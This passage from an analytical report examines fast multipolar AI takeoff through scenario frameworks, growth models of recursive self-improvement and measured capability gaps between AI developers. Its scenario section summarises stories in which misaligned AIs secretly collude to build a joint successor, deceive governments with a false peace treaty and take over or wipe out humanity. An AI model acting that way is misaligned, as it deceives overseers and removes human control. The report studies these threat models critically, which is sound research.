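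A fast multipolar takeoff therefore needs several conditions to hold at once. Progress has to avoid a sudden jump, and AI research has to speed itself up. Ideas and code have to pass easily between projects, costs must not shut out all but one of them, and no leader can be able to eliminate the rest. These conditions are compatible, but they conflict to some extent. A developer has more reason to keep an advance secret when its own AI can make more use of it. Martin and Eth think a faster takeoff makes concentration more likely, since AI development would probably accelerate more than the society around it, but they call the size of this effect highly uncertain. They also set aside the possibility that a government deliberately gathers most research into one project.

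*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, covers the three views named above and those of Kokotajlo and Eric Drexler. Of these five, only Christiano's has a definite yes for an intelligence explosion and a definite no for one project getting massively ahead. Rice is unsure whether Hanson's view includes an intelligence explosion and has difficulty placing Drexler, who expects many AI services to improve one another, rather than a single agent to improve itself.

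A fast multipolar takeoff is hard to record in Rice's table because the column meant to capture abruptness excludes cases with several winners. The table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. If three developers made the same leap in the same week, none of them would meet this definition, however abrupt the leap was.

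### Futures built from yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, bases the five scenarios in *The future of AI* on speed and polarity. Progress is fast if automated research leads rapidly to fully autonomous, general-purpose AI agents, and gradual if it levels off and leaves narrower applications. Development is centralised if a single actor dominates it and decentralised if several compete. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

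Behind these axes are nine yes-or-no questions, which the Centre for Future Generations selected from an initial 25 factors:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Could AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method that keeps AI true to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
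- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects to outpace each other?
- Do at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models?

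Nine such questions allow 512 combinations. The fast multipolar ones are roughly the 128 with automated research and no clear front-runner. The Centre then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it dropped arms races without automated research because it thought governments would be unlikely to escalate over AI that couldn't speed up its own development. It also dropped powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less important for policy than cases with misuse. Of the exclusions the Centre describes, only this last one affects the 128 fast multipolar combinations. It removes a quarter of them, leaving 96 when the Centre began grouping combinations into stories.

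The Centre also ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China unless an international agreement existed. The two contradict each other if the front-runner is American, since it can't be both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. But a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both definitions, read literally. The Centre defines a narrow lead inconsistently, as less than a year in its list of questions and as at least a year when it explains the exclusion.

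The one-year threshold is also too coarse for a fast takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts one month and the leader is eleven months ahead. By the Centre's definition there is no clear front-runner, but the leader finishes ten months before anyone else starts. The Centre considered asking whether a developer had gone from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this question out of the nine because it expected such an abrupt change mainly to raise the chance of misalignment. But the change would also affect how many developers could be in takeoff at once, and without that question the framework cannot connect speed with polarity. The question about research speed is a weak substitute, since a threefold acceleration only fits three years of progress into one.

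### Rivals a few months apart

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell the Centre's stories year by year. In Arms Race, America's three leading AI companies start as competitors. In 2026, the fictional FrontierAI shows officials a model that can find unknown software flaws by itself, and the US President brings all three companies into a secret project. China soon finds out and merges its own companies into a consortium with the state. As the race speeds up, the number of independent developers falls to one in each country.

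In 2027, China steals several FrontierAI models with an insider's help, and by June its project has caught up. It soon falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks practical knowledge that the stolen models don't provide. In February 2028, an American cyberattack on the Chinese project's power supply sets it back another month. Projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, and China's leaders fear that such AI could neutralise their nuclear weapons. In July, China proposes a pause in military AI development, linked to its demands over Taiwan. The United States refuses because it couldn't reliably verify the pause.

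In one ending, China invades Taiwan, largely automated forces retaliate within seconds, and both sides strike data centres. The United States finally warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. In the other, China blockades Taiwan and threatens to escalate, but the two governments agree to pause some of their military AI programmes. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories. The EU helps with the monitoring, argues that it can't inspect what it doesn't understand, and obtains advanced AI of its own, so the world settles into three blocs. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that such a race would lead to acute conflict, but added the second ending after experts suggested that states might act more cautiously.

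Neither ending of Arms Race reaches a completed takeoff. One stops in the middle of a war, and in the other several powers remain in balance because they halted the race shortly before superhuman AI was due. The scenario therefore describes only the approach to a fast multipolar takeoff.

Take-off goes further, with FrontierAI and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, each automating nearly all of their research by the summer of 2028. FrontierAI releases its most advanced system in November. Two months later, UnboundAI responds with a family of superintelligent agents, two of which anyone can download. By the end of 2029, second-tier companies in both countries have released superintelligent models too. FrontierAI claims at the end of 2027 to have reached human-level AI, and two rival systems far beyond that level appear about a year later. A year is slightly too long to count as fast, but the scenario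 is otherwise a clear case of several developers going through takeoff together.

The real lead may differ from the two months between the releases, because the model FrontierAI makes public when it claims human-level AI in 2027 is already five months out of date. A rival or government that looked only at public releases could badly misjudge who was ahead and by how much.

In the more hopeful ending of Take-off, AI systems mostly act in line with human welfare and the economy grows by more than 10% a year, but people have less and less say in what happens. In the other ending, most advanced AI systems are misaligned and have conflicting goals, and they avoid open conflict for fear of destroying one another. After months of secret negotiations, they agree to build a single successor that will pursue a weighted mix of their goals. They need six weeks to work out how to make it keep to the agreement,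 and it then replaces them all. The world ends up with one power even though several developers completed the takeoff and none of the AI systems conquered the others.

A similar bargain appears in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. China steals an advanced model from the leading American company early in 2027, and by autumn China's leading company is about two months behind. Signs then appear that the American company's newest AI is misaligned, and the story splits depending on whether the company slows down.

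In the race ending, the company carries on, partly because its rival is so close. Its AI later negotiates a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor. The two governments believe they are getting a peace treaty, but the successor serves the goals of the two AIs and eventually wipes out humanity. In the other ending, which follows the same two-month lead, the US government transfers much of the trailing American companies' computing power to the leader. This leaves fewer developers in the race and gives the leader room to slow down and build a safer system.

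The two stories are not independent support for the idea that rival AIs would merge, because the Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were among the 20 experts it consulted. The idea also requires each AI to be able to check that the successor, which its rival helped design, will honour the bargain, and nobody has yet demonstrated that ability. If either AI could secretly give the successor its own goals, the other would have little reason to hand over its power.

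### Work that leaves the combination out

Some writers deliberately exclude fast multipolar takeoff. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) examines how harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could worsen one another until together they amounted to a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor will decisively dominate the world in the coming decades, and that change will remain slow enough for people to cope with, at least if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions. He does not argue that either assumption is true, but considers what could go wrong if both are.

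Each assumption excludes only an extreme. Bales counts even the years of American supremacy after the Cold War as multipolar, because other countries and companies could still check the United States. He contrasts his manageable pace with radical change over weeks, days or hours. A six-month takeoff lies between the two, and whether it fits his assumptions depends on how quickly institutions could adapt. But the harms he studies would look different in such a takeoff. Governments might have one budget cycle, or none, to respond to all of them.

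*Definitions for Conditions*, a list of options for building AI scenarios, also omits the combination, though less obviously. It treats speed and distribution as separate dimensions, and one distribution option is explicitly multipolar, with leading companies in several countries at a similar technological level. But its only speed options are a slow takeoff of decades or longer and two moderate ones that last from many months to just under a decade. "Foom" appears under another heading, as a level of capability that AI reaches by improving itself. Someone describing three companies racing through a two-month takeoff could choose that level and the multipolar option, but would still have to record the speed as moderate.

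The combination of a fast takeoff and several developers has therefore received some attention but little development. Several frameworks allow for it, and Christiano and Hanson hold views close to it. But only a few stories follow rival developers through a fast takeoff, and a single AI ends up in charge in both Take-off's darker ending and the race ending of AI 2027.

### Stories, surveys and probabilities

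Detailed scenarios are a poor guide to likelihood. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only about a 35% chance of coming true as told, even though the extra detail may make it more convincing. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. Writing a scenario is more useful as a test of consistency, because the author has to say what happens next. The Flash Economy, for example, needs a reason for the leading organisation to accept a truce. The story is much less plausible if nobody can supply a good one, though finding one would show only that the story is possible.

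The number of scenarios of a given kind is no better as a measure of probability, since it partly reflects what writers have recently been thinking about. The Centre changed an ending of Take-off to include a wider spread of developers after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had released competitive models. That was a sensible response to new evidence, but a count of multipolar scenarios made a year earlier would have been lower without any difference in how a takeoff would work.

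Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been responsible. On average, respondents gave 16% to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence, 18% to the first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like", 16% to the second part, 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to everything else. These figures sum to 101% because of rounding.

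None of the named scenarios was a fast takeover by many AI systems. Respondents who thought the Flash Economy was the most likely disaster would probably have chosen "other", while those who expected two governments to go to war during a fast takeoff might have chosen war. The figures are also conditional on a catastrophe, and some fast multipolar takeoffs might end well, so even an option describing such a takeoff wouldn't have shown how likely one is.

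Other surveys have dealt with speed alone. Bales cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues as evidence that many AI researchers take seriously the possibility of AI rapidly becoming more sophisticated. But no prominent survey seems to have asked about speed and polarity jointly, and answers to separate questions don't give the probability of both together. Suppose experts thought there was a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 60% chance that several developers would hold comparable power after a takeoff of any speed. The chance of both could be as low as zero, if every fast takeoff left one developer dominant, or as high as 40%, if none did. It would be 24% if speed and polarity were independent, but Bostrom argues that they aren't.

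A survey could narrow this range by asking how likely several powers would be after a takeoff of two weeks, six months or two years. It would have to tell respondents whether to count companies, governments or AI systems. It should also say when to count them, because in AI 2027 the count would be two just before the deal and one soon afterwards.

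## Growth models with several developers

A developer's fixed time lead over its rivals becomes a large capability gap once AI capability doubles several times within that period. Growth models can help estimate when that would happen, if it happens at all. Most of them describe a single developer, or treat the whole industry as a single developer, so one has to work out the consequences for rivals separately.

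### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues use a model in which AI systems do all the research. The growth rate of software quality, *g*, is proportional to

*E*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed supply of chips, the model assumes that *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the easier ideas are gone.

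The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start. By then, a follower on the same path but two months behind would be three doublings behind, and the leader's advantage in software quality would have risen from about 1.4 times to about 8 times.

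The estimates are much less certain than this calculation suggests. The 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1 in one subfield, from 0.4 to 2.7 in another and from 1.1 to 3.2 in the third, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. The data also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power, so part of the apparent return to research may come from the added computing power, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

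The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord caps λ at 1 in his version of the equation because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, *r* would be just under 1. Re-estimating with λ capped at 1 would probably change β too, so this doesn't show that *r* is too high, but it is a reason to treat the estimate of *r* with caution.

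If *r* is below 1, a lead of a fixed number of months becomes less valuable over time. For example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, a doubling that takes 4.5 months at first takes nearly 13 months after five doublings, and the advantage from a two-month lead shrinks from 1.4 times to 1.1 times. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites another estimate of *r*, 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about a 50% chance that software progress alone would accelerate.

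All of these figures describe full automation, which no developer has reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback is at today's level of automation. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate without additional people or chips only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. On their numbers, doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points, which makes research roughly one and a half times as productive. For progress to accelerate, the same doubling would have to make research almost twice as productive.

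Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimates they review of AI's effect on researchers' productivity are the researchers' own, and range from 1.4 times to about 4 times. Their model doesn't predict that software feedback at its present strength would by itself make a lead of a couple of months keep growing, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

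### A two-month lead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the follower two months behind. The numbers here are illustrative. Let *S* be capability as a multiple of the leader's starting capability. If *S* grows exponentially at a rate of 1 a year, the leader is always *e*^(1/6), or about 1.18, times as capable as the follower.

Now let growth speed up according to the formula

*S*(*t*) = (1 − 0.5*t*)^(−2)

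where *t* is time in years. Growth starts at the same rate of 1 a year, but the rate doubles every time *S* quadruples. Suppose also that progress stops at *S* = 100, because neither developer can find further improvements.

| Time | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 years | 16 | 9 | 1.78 |
| 1.8 years, when the leader reaches the limit | 100 | 30 | 3.36 |
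| One month later | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Two months later | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Without a limit, the formula would make *S* infinite after two years, which is impossible. The limit also determines how large the gap becomes. If progress stopped at 10,000 instead of 100, the leader would briefly be 87 times as capable as the follower, but the follower would still catch up two months after the leader reached the limit.

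Whether one developer ends up in control therefore depends on whether the leader can disable its rival in those two months. A growth model can give the length of this period and the size of the gap, but not how long an attack would take.

The example also assumes that both developers have equal computing power. If the follower had half as many chips, and research speed were proportional to the number of chips, every stage would take it twice as long. It would then reach *S* = 100 almost two years after the leader, even though it started only two months behind.

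It is also hard to say what being 3.36 times as capable means. Ord points out that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. Reliability also looks different depending on the measure. If the leader's AI fails in one task out of a thousand and the follower's in one out of a hundred, the leader's can go ten times as long between failures, but the success rates are close, at 99.9% and 99%. Whether the difference matters depends on how much harm a failure does.

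A lead in AI research may not extend to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, while improving more slowly at other skills for lack of data. The leader could then be far ahead at making training cheaper but only slightly ahead at planning a military operation or running a company.

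### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers, whether human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which implies that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, a developer could use the savings from more efficient software to train a more capable model, but a useful test of that model would have to be correspondingly larger, so the same chips would allow no more tests than before.

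Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller training runs, and AI might help them do it better. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. By one estimate they cite, experiments took up about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, compared with 10% for final training runs.

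If chips are the bottleneck, adding AI researchers soon stops helping. A small lead in software then doesn't compound, and two developers with equal numbers of chips stay close. But the takeoff is unlikely to be fast, because expanding the supply of chips takes years. The bottleneck makes several winners more likely mainly by slowing everyone down, and a developer with far more chips than its rivals can still pull away.

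A partial bottleneck could produce short spurts of growth instead. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however efficient that step becomes. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts are likely, since AI will probably be better at some parts of model-building than at others. The leader would rush ahead and then stall, giving a follower two months behind time to catch up. If the follower then found a way to speed up the other step first, it would take the lead.

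Money could relieve the shortage of chips. Revenue from more capable AI buys computing power, which makes the AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model and note that it can operate within a single company. The loop favours the leader if customers always switch to the best system available. But outside investors still finance most of the leading developers' spending, so a follower that investors believe in can keep buying chips even if its sales are disappointing.

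### How short a round of improvement can get

The formula for the two-month lead treats improvement as continuous. Ord instead models it as a series of separate rounds, each lasting one generation time.

He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI does the research, and computers initially take two years to double in speed. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which gives infinitely many doublings in four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, however, speed would eventually double once a month.

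Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is likely. Developers can change the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but those changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He sketches a takeoff in which growth accelerates as AI replaces human researchers and the rounds become shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off.

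With two developers on this path, the gap widens only while the rounds are getting shorter. Suppose each round makes AI 1.5 times as capable. When a round takes three months, a follower two months behind is one round behind for two-thirds of the time and level with the leader for the rest. When a round takes two weeks, the same follower is four or five rounds behind, which makes the leader about five to eight times as capable. If rounds can't get shorter than two weeks, the gap stays in that range until progress levels off. This advantage is much smaller than the one the formula gives as *t* approaches two years.

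The gap closes at the end only if both developers level off at the same capability. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Physical limits on computing would be the same for everyone, as would limits on what can be inferred from the available evidence. But progress might also stop because of the training data, the type of AI design or the abilities of the system that began the process. Two developers might then stop at different levels, and the more capable one would keep its advantage until its rival got around the obstacle. The worked example, in which the follower arrives two months later, assumes that both have the same ceiling.

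### Improvements that spread between developers

In the examples so far, the follower makes every improvement by itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when developers also benefit from one another's work. He begins with a single developer and a reproduction number, *R*, which has a threshold at 1 like the reproduction number of a disease:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

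Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. For example, if *a* is 3, χ is one half and σ is 2, *R* is 0.75, so each improvement leads to a smaller one in the next development cycle and the effect dies away. If *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. In the simplest version of the model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing *R*, so a race between developers can be very fast without being self-amplifying.

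For several developers, Burtsev uses a matrix, a grid of numbers in which each entry gives the effect of one developer's improvements on its own or another developer's later research. The group is self-amplifying if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a pattern of improvements that keeps the same proportions between developers.

Suppose two developers each have a self-term of 0.8 and a cross-term of 0.4. Neither is self-amplifying on its own, since an improvement of one unit leads to 0.8 in the next cycle and 0.64 in the one after. But if both improve by one unit, each improves by 1.2 in the next cycle, 0.8 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, and by 1.44 in the one after. The largest eigenvalue is 1.2, so the pair is self-amplifying.

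The same matrix gives the effect on the gap between them. Suppose that only A makes the initial improvement:

| Cycle | Effect on A | Effect on B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 0.06 |

The total grows by 20% in each cycle, while the gap shrinks to 40% of its previous size. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, a shrinking gap means that the ratio of the two developers' capabilities is approaching 1. With self-terms of 1.2 and cross-terms of 0.1, the pair's joint progress is still self-amplifying, but the gap grows by 10% in each cycle.

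For two otherwise identical developers, joint progress amplifies itself only if the self-term plus the cross-term exceeds 1, and any gap between them closes only if the self-term minus the cross-term is below 1. Both can happen together only if spillovers are strong.

The cross-terms, which represent what developers learn from each other, may be hard to maintain. Adding the terms together assumes that the developers discover different things. If both find the same technique in the same month, neither can learn it from the other, and the cross-terms are smaller than they appear. Secrecy would also reduce them.

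Spillovers also take time, which limits the speed of the process. However much research the developers do, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than ln(*R*)/τ a year, where τ is the delay in years before the improvement benefits later research. If *R* is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. A group of developers can therefore be self-amplifying and still very far from a fast takeoff.

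Burtsev compares three ways of organising AI development. In his model, AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) is halfway up an arbitrary capability scale, and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way up. The times are for the first developer to reach each point.

| Case | Main assumptions | Time to AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | The leader's self-term is 1 and its rivals' are lower. Little spreads between them, and the delay is 0.3 years. | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
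| Open ecosystem | All self-terms are below 1, but a lot spreads between developers. Research effort is 20% below the reference level, and the delay is 0.5 years. | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | All self-terms are below 1, and spillovers between blocs are uneven. Research effort is 20% above the reference level, and the delay is one year. | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |

Burtsev stresses that the parameters are illustrative, and the results aren't forecasts. No data yet establish how strong the feedback is, how quickly research gets harder or how much one developer's work helps another. The cases also differ in several ways at once, but the open ecosystem has less research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories. Both should slow it down, so its shorter path to superintelligence must come from the feedback and spillovers he assumed. In the closed case, the laboratories'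 capabilities gradually diverge because each laboratory keeps most of its gains to itself.

In this model, openness can keep developers close together, but it also leaves everyone less time between AGI and superintelligence.

None of the three cases is a fast takeoff. Burtsev does report a much faster run with only one developer. In that run, the feedback parameter *a* is five times as large as in the trajectory he used as the starting point for the three cases, and the step from AGI to superintelligence takes about five months. Although the model was built to include rivals, he reports no run that combines such strong feedback with several developers.

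### Software, chips and factories

Other explosions might follow a software explosion. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or, with the help of robots, builds and runs the factories that make the chips. Forethought expects AI to automate these activities in that order and describes three possible explosions, each adding another loop.

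In the table, effective computing power counts more efficient software as if it were extra chips. Forethought describes its numbers as very rough, and the chances of acceleration leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing power | Likely distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
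| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times | Potentially very concentrated, most likely in the United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times | Wider, including countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | About 10²³ times with energy captured on Earth | Broad, including countries such as China and Saudi Arabia |

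Power is most concentrated in a software explosion because a developer can carry it out with the chips it already owns. To get better chips, it needs chip designers and makers of chipmaking equipment. To get many more chips, it also needs mines, builders and power stations, which a country with a strong industrial base might be able to expand faster than the United States.

Concentration among the owners of chips and algorithms could still leave several developers at the front. If three American companies had similar numbers of chips and similar software, for example, a software explosion could put all three far ahead of most of the world. Forethought's prediction that one company might dominate depends on an explosion large enough for the leader to pull far ahead of these rivals too.

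Forethought considers it conceivable that effective computing power could eventually double about once a day. At that speed, the whole 10¹²-fold improvement in software would take about 40 days, less than a two-month lead. However, progress would have to accelerate for some time to reach that speed, and the time needed to train models or a lower physical limit could prevent it from ever getting there.

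The follower's chances depend just as much on what happens when software progress levels off. In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the chip loops start slowly. A follower two months behind would reach the same slowdown long before the leader could build a new factory. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in making chips. The chip loops then start driving progress before software noticeably slows, so the follower has no pause in which to catch up. The leader would still depend on the companies and countries that make its chips, and they could also sell to its rivals or refuse to sell to anyone.

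### Assumptions that lead to one winner or several

The models give different answers about polarity mostly because of what they assume about these factors:

| Factor | One winner is more likely if | Several winners are more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | *r* stays well above 1 for many doublings | *r* is close to 1 or below it |
| Length of a round of improvement | Rounds become much shorter than the time lead | Rounds stay about as long as the lead |
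| Limits on progress | The limit is very high, or higher for the leader | The limit is low and the same for everyone |
| Computing power | The leader has far more chips | Several developers have similar numbers |
| Spillovers | Rivals learn little, or learn it too late | Rivals quickly benefit from most improvements |
| The leader's window | The leader can stop its rivals before they catch up | Stopping them takes longer than the lead |

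Several of the conditions that favour more than one winner also make a fast takeoff less likely. Low returns to research, long rounds of improvement and a shortage of chips for experiments all keep the gap between developers small by slowing growth, so they do little to raise the chance of a fast multipolar takeoff.

For several developers to take off at once, growth has to be fast while something else keeps them close together. Similar supplies of chips would prevent one developer from moving along the same path twice as fast as the others. Quick spillovers from the leader to the others would shorten its lead. If software progress had the same limit for everyone, followers could catch up after the leader reached it, unless the leader had already used its advantage against them or better chips immediately carried it further ahead.

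These conditions can also conflict. Faster self-improvement strengthens the case for secrecy, so the cross-terms may fall as the self-terms rise. With self-terms of 0.8 and cross-terms of 0.4, the gap between two developers shrinks by more than half in each cycle. If the self-terms rose to 1.3 and the cross-terms fell to 0.1, their joint progress would speed up and the gap would grow by 20% per cycle. A takeoff that began with several developers close together could then end with one far ahead.

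## Measured gaps between AI developers

The growth examples assumed a lead of two months. Researchers can estimate real leads by giving developers' models the same tests and comparing when each developer reached a given score. By such estimates, the three leading American companies were between zero and about four months apart in the autumn of 2026. Chinese developers were roughly four to seven months behind the American leaders.

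### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Many of these comparisons rely on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues used. A single test soon stops distinguishing between the best models because they all answer nearly everything correctly. The index now includes more than fifty tests, according to Globaia, a website that charts the scores.

The statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test, and assumes that the model's score on the test, as a fraction of full marks, is

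1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half marks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both sets. The calculation uses no information about release dates or computing power, so the rise in scores over time isn't an assumption of the method.

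The size of a point is arbitrary, like that of a degree of temperature, so a ten-point lead doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable. The scale gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. One can convert points into time by dividing them by the rate at which the best score has been rising, about 14 points a year since September 2024.

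### The three leading companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. No later model has led for nearly as long. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These figures measure how often someone releases a record-breaking model, not how far one developer is ahead of another. Suppose two companies progress at the same rate and each releases a model every 14 weeks, with the releases alternating at even intervals. The lead would change every seven weeks, although neither company's internal models would ever be ahead of the other's. Tenures can also be short when one company has a long lead. If one company replaced its own best model every seven weeks for two years, the median tenure would be seven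 weeks, but its rivals might be two years behind. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading company, over a longer period than the one with 17 changes of leading model. If both counts use the same scores, a company replaced its own model in at least five of the 17 changes.

The difference between two models' scores is a better guide to the time lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Both scores are a point higher in another edition of the index, so the gap is two points either way, or about seven weeks at 14 points a year.

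Anthropic caught up sooner than that, in 19 days going by release dates. Its Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, tied with Astra at 169 in scores published on 23 October in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Fable 5.1 scored 166 in the same set, so its gap to Astra had grown from two points to three, or from seven weeks to eleven, though neither model had changed.

Google's figures changed even more. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scored 157, 12 points or about ten months behind Astra. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public on 13 October, scored 166, only three points behind. Google could probably already build better models than its recent releases, since Flash models are its smaller and cheaper line and it is unlikely to have made eight months of progress in six weeks.

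Anthropic then moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 174 in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November, five points above October's best score, or about four months of progress. But Epoch had changed its statistical method a week earlier, which may account for some of the five points.

The lead also depends on how much computing power a model may use on each question. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, taking first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led this index only at its maximum setting, and that one step lower the top models all tied at 62.

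In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. If prices reflected the computing power used, OpenAI could have run two and a half times as many AI workers of the same quality as Fable 5.1's developer could on the same chips. That would be a substantial advantage in automated research, but prices also depend on profit margins and discounts, so the real difference is unknown.

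The ranking also changes with the subject. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software engineering is probably closer than mathematics to the daily work of AI research, so Anthropic may have been slightly ahead on the more useful measure for predicting who would automate research first, even though OpenAI led the general index that week.

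### How uncertain the scores are

Differences of two or three points are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.35, with an interval from 155.79 to 167.47. At 14 points a year, that interval covers ten months of progress. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came out a week apart in April, were two points apart, and their intervals almost completely overlapped.

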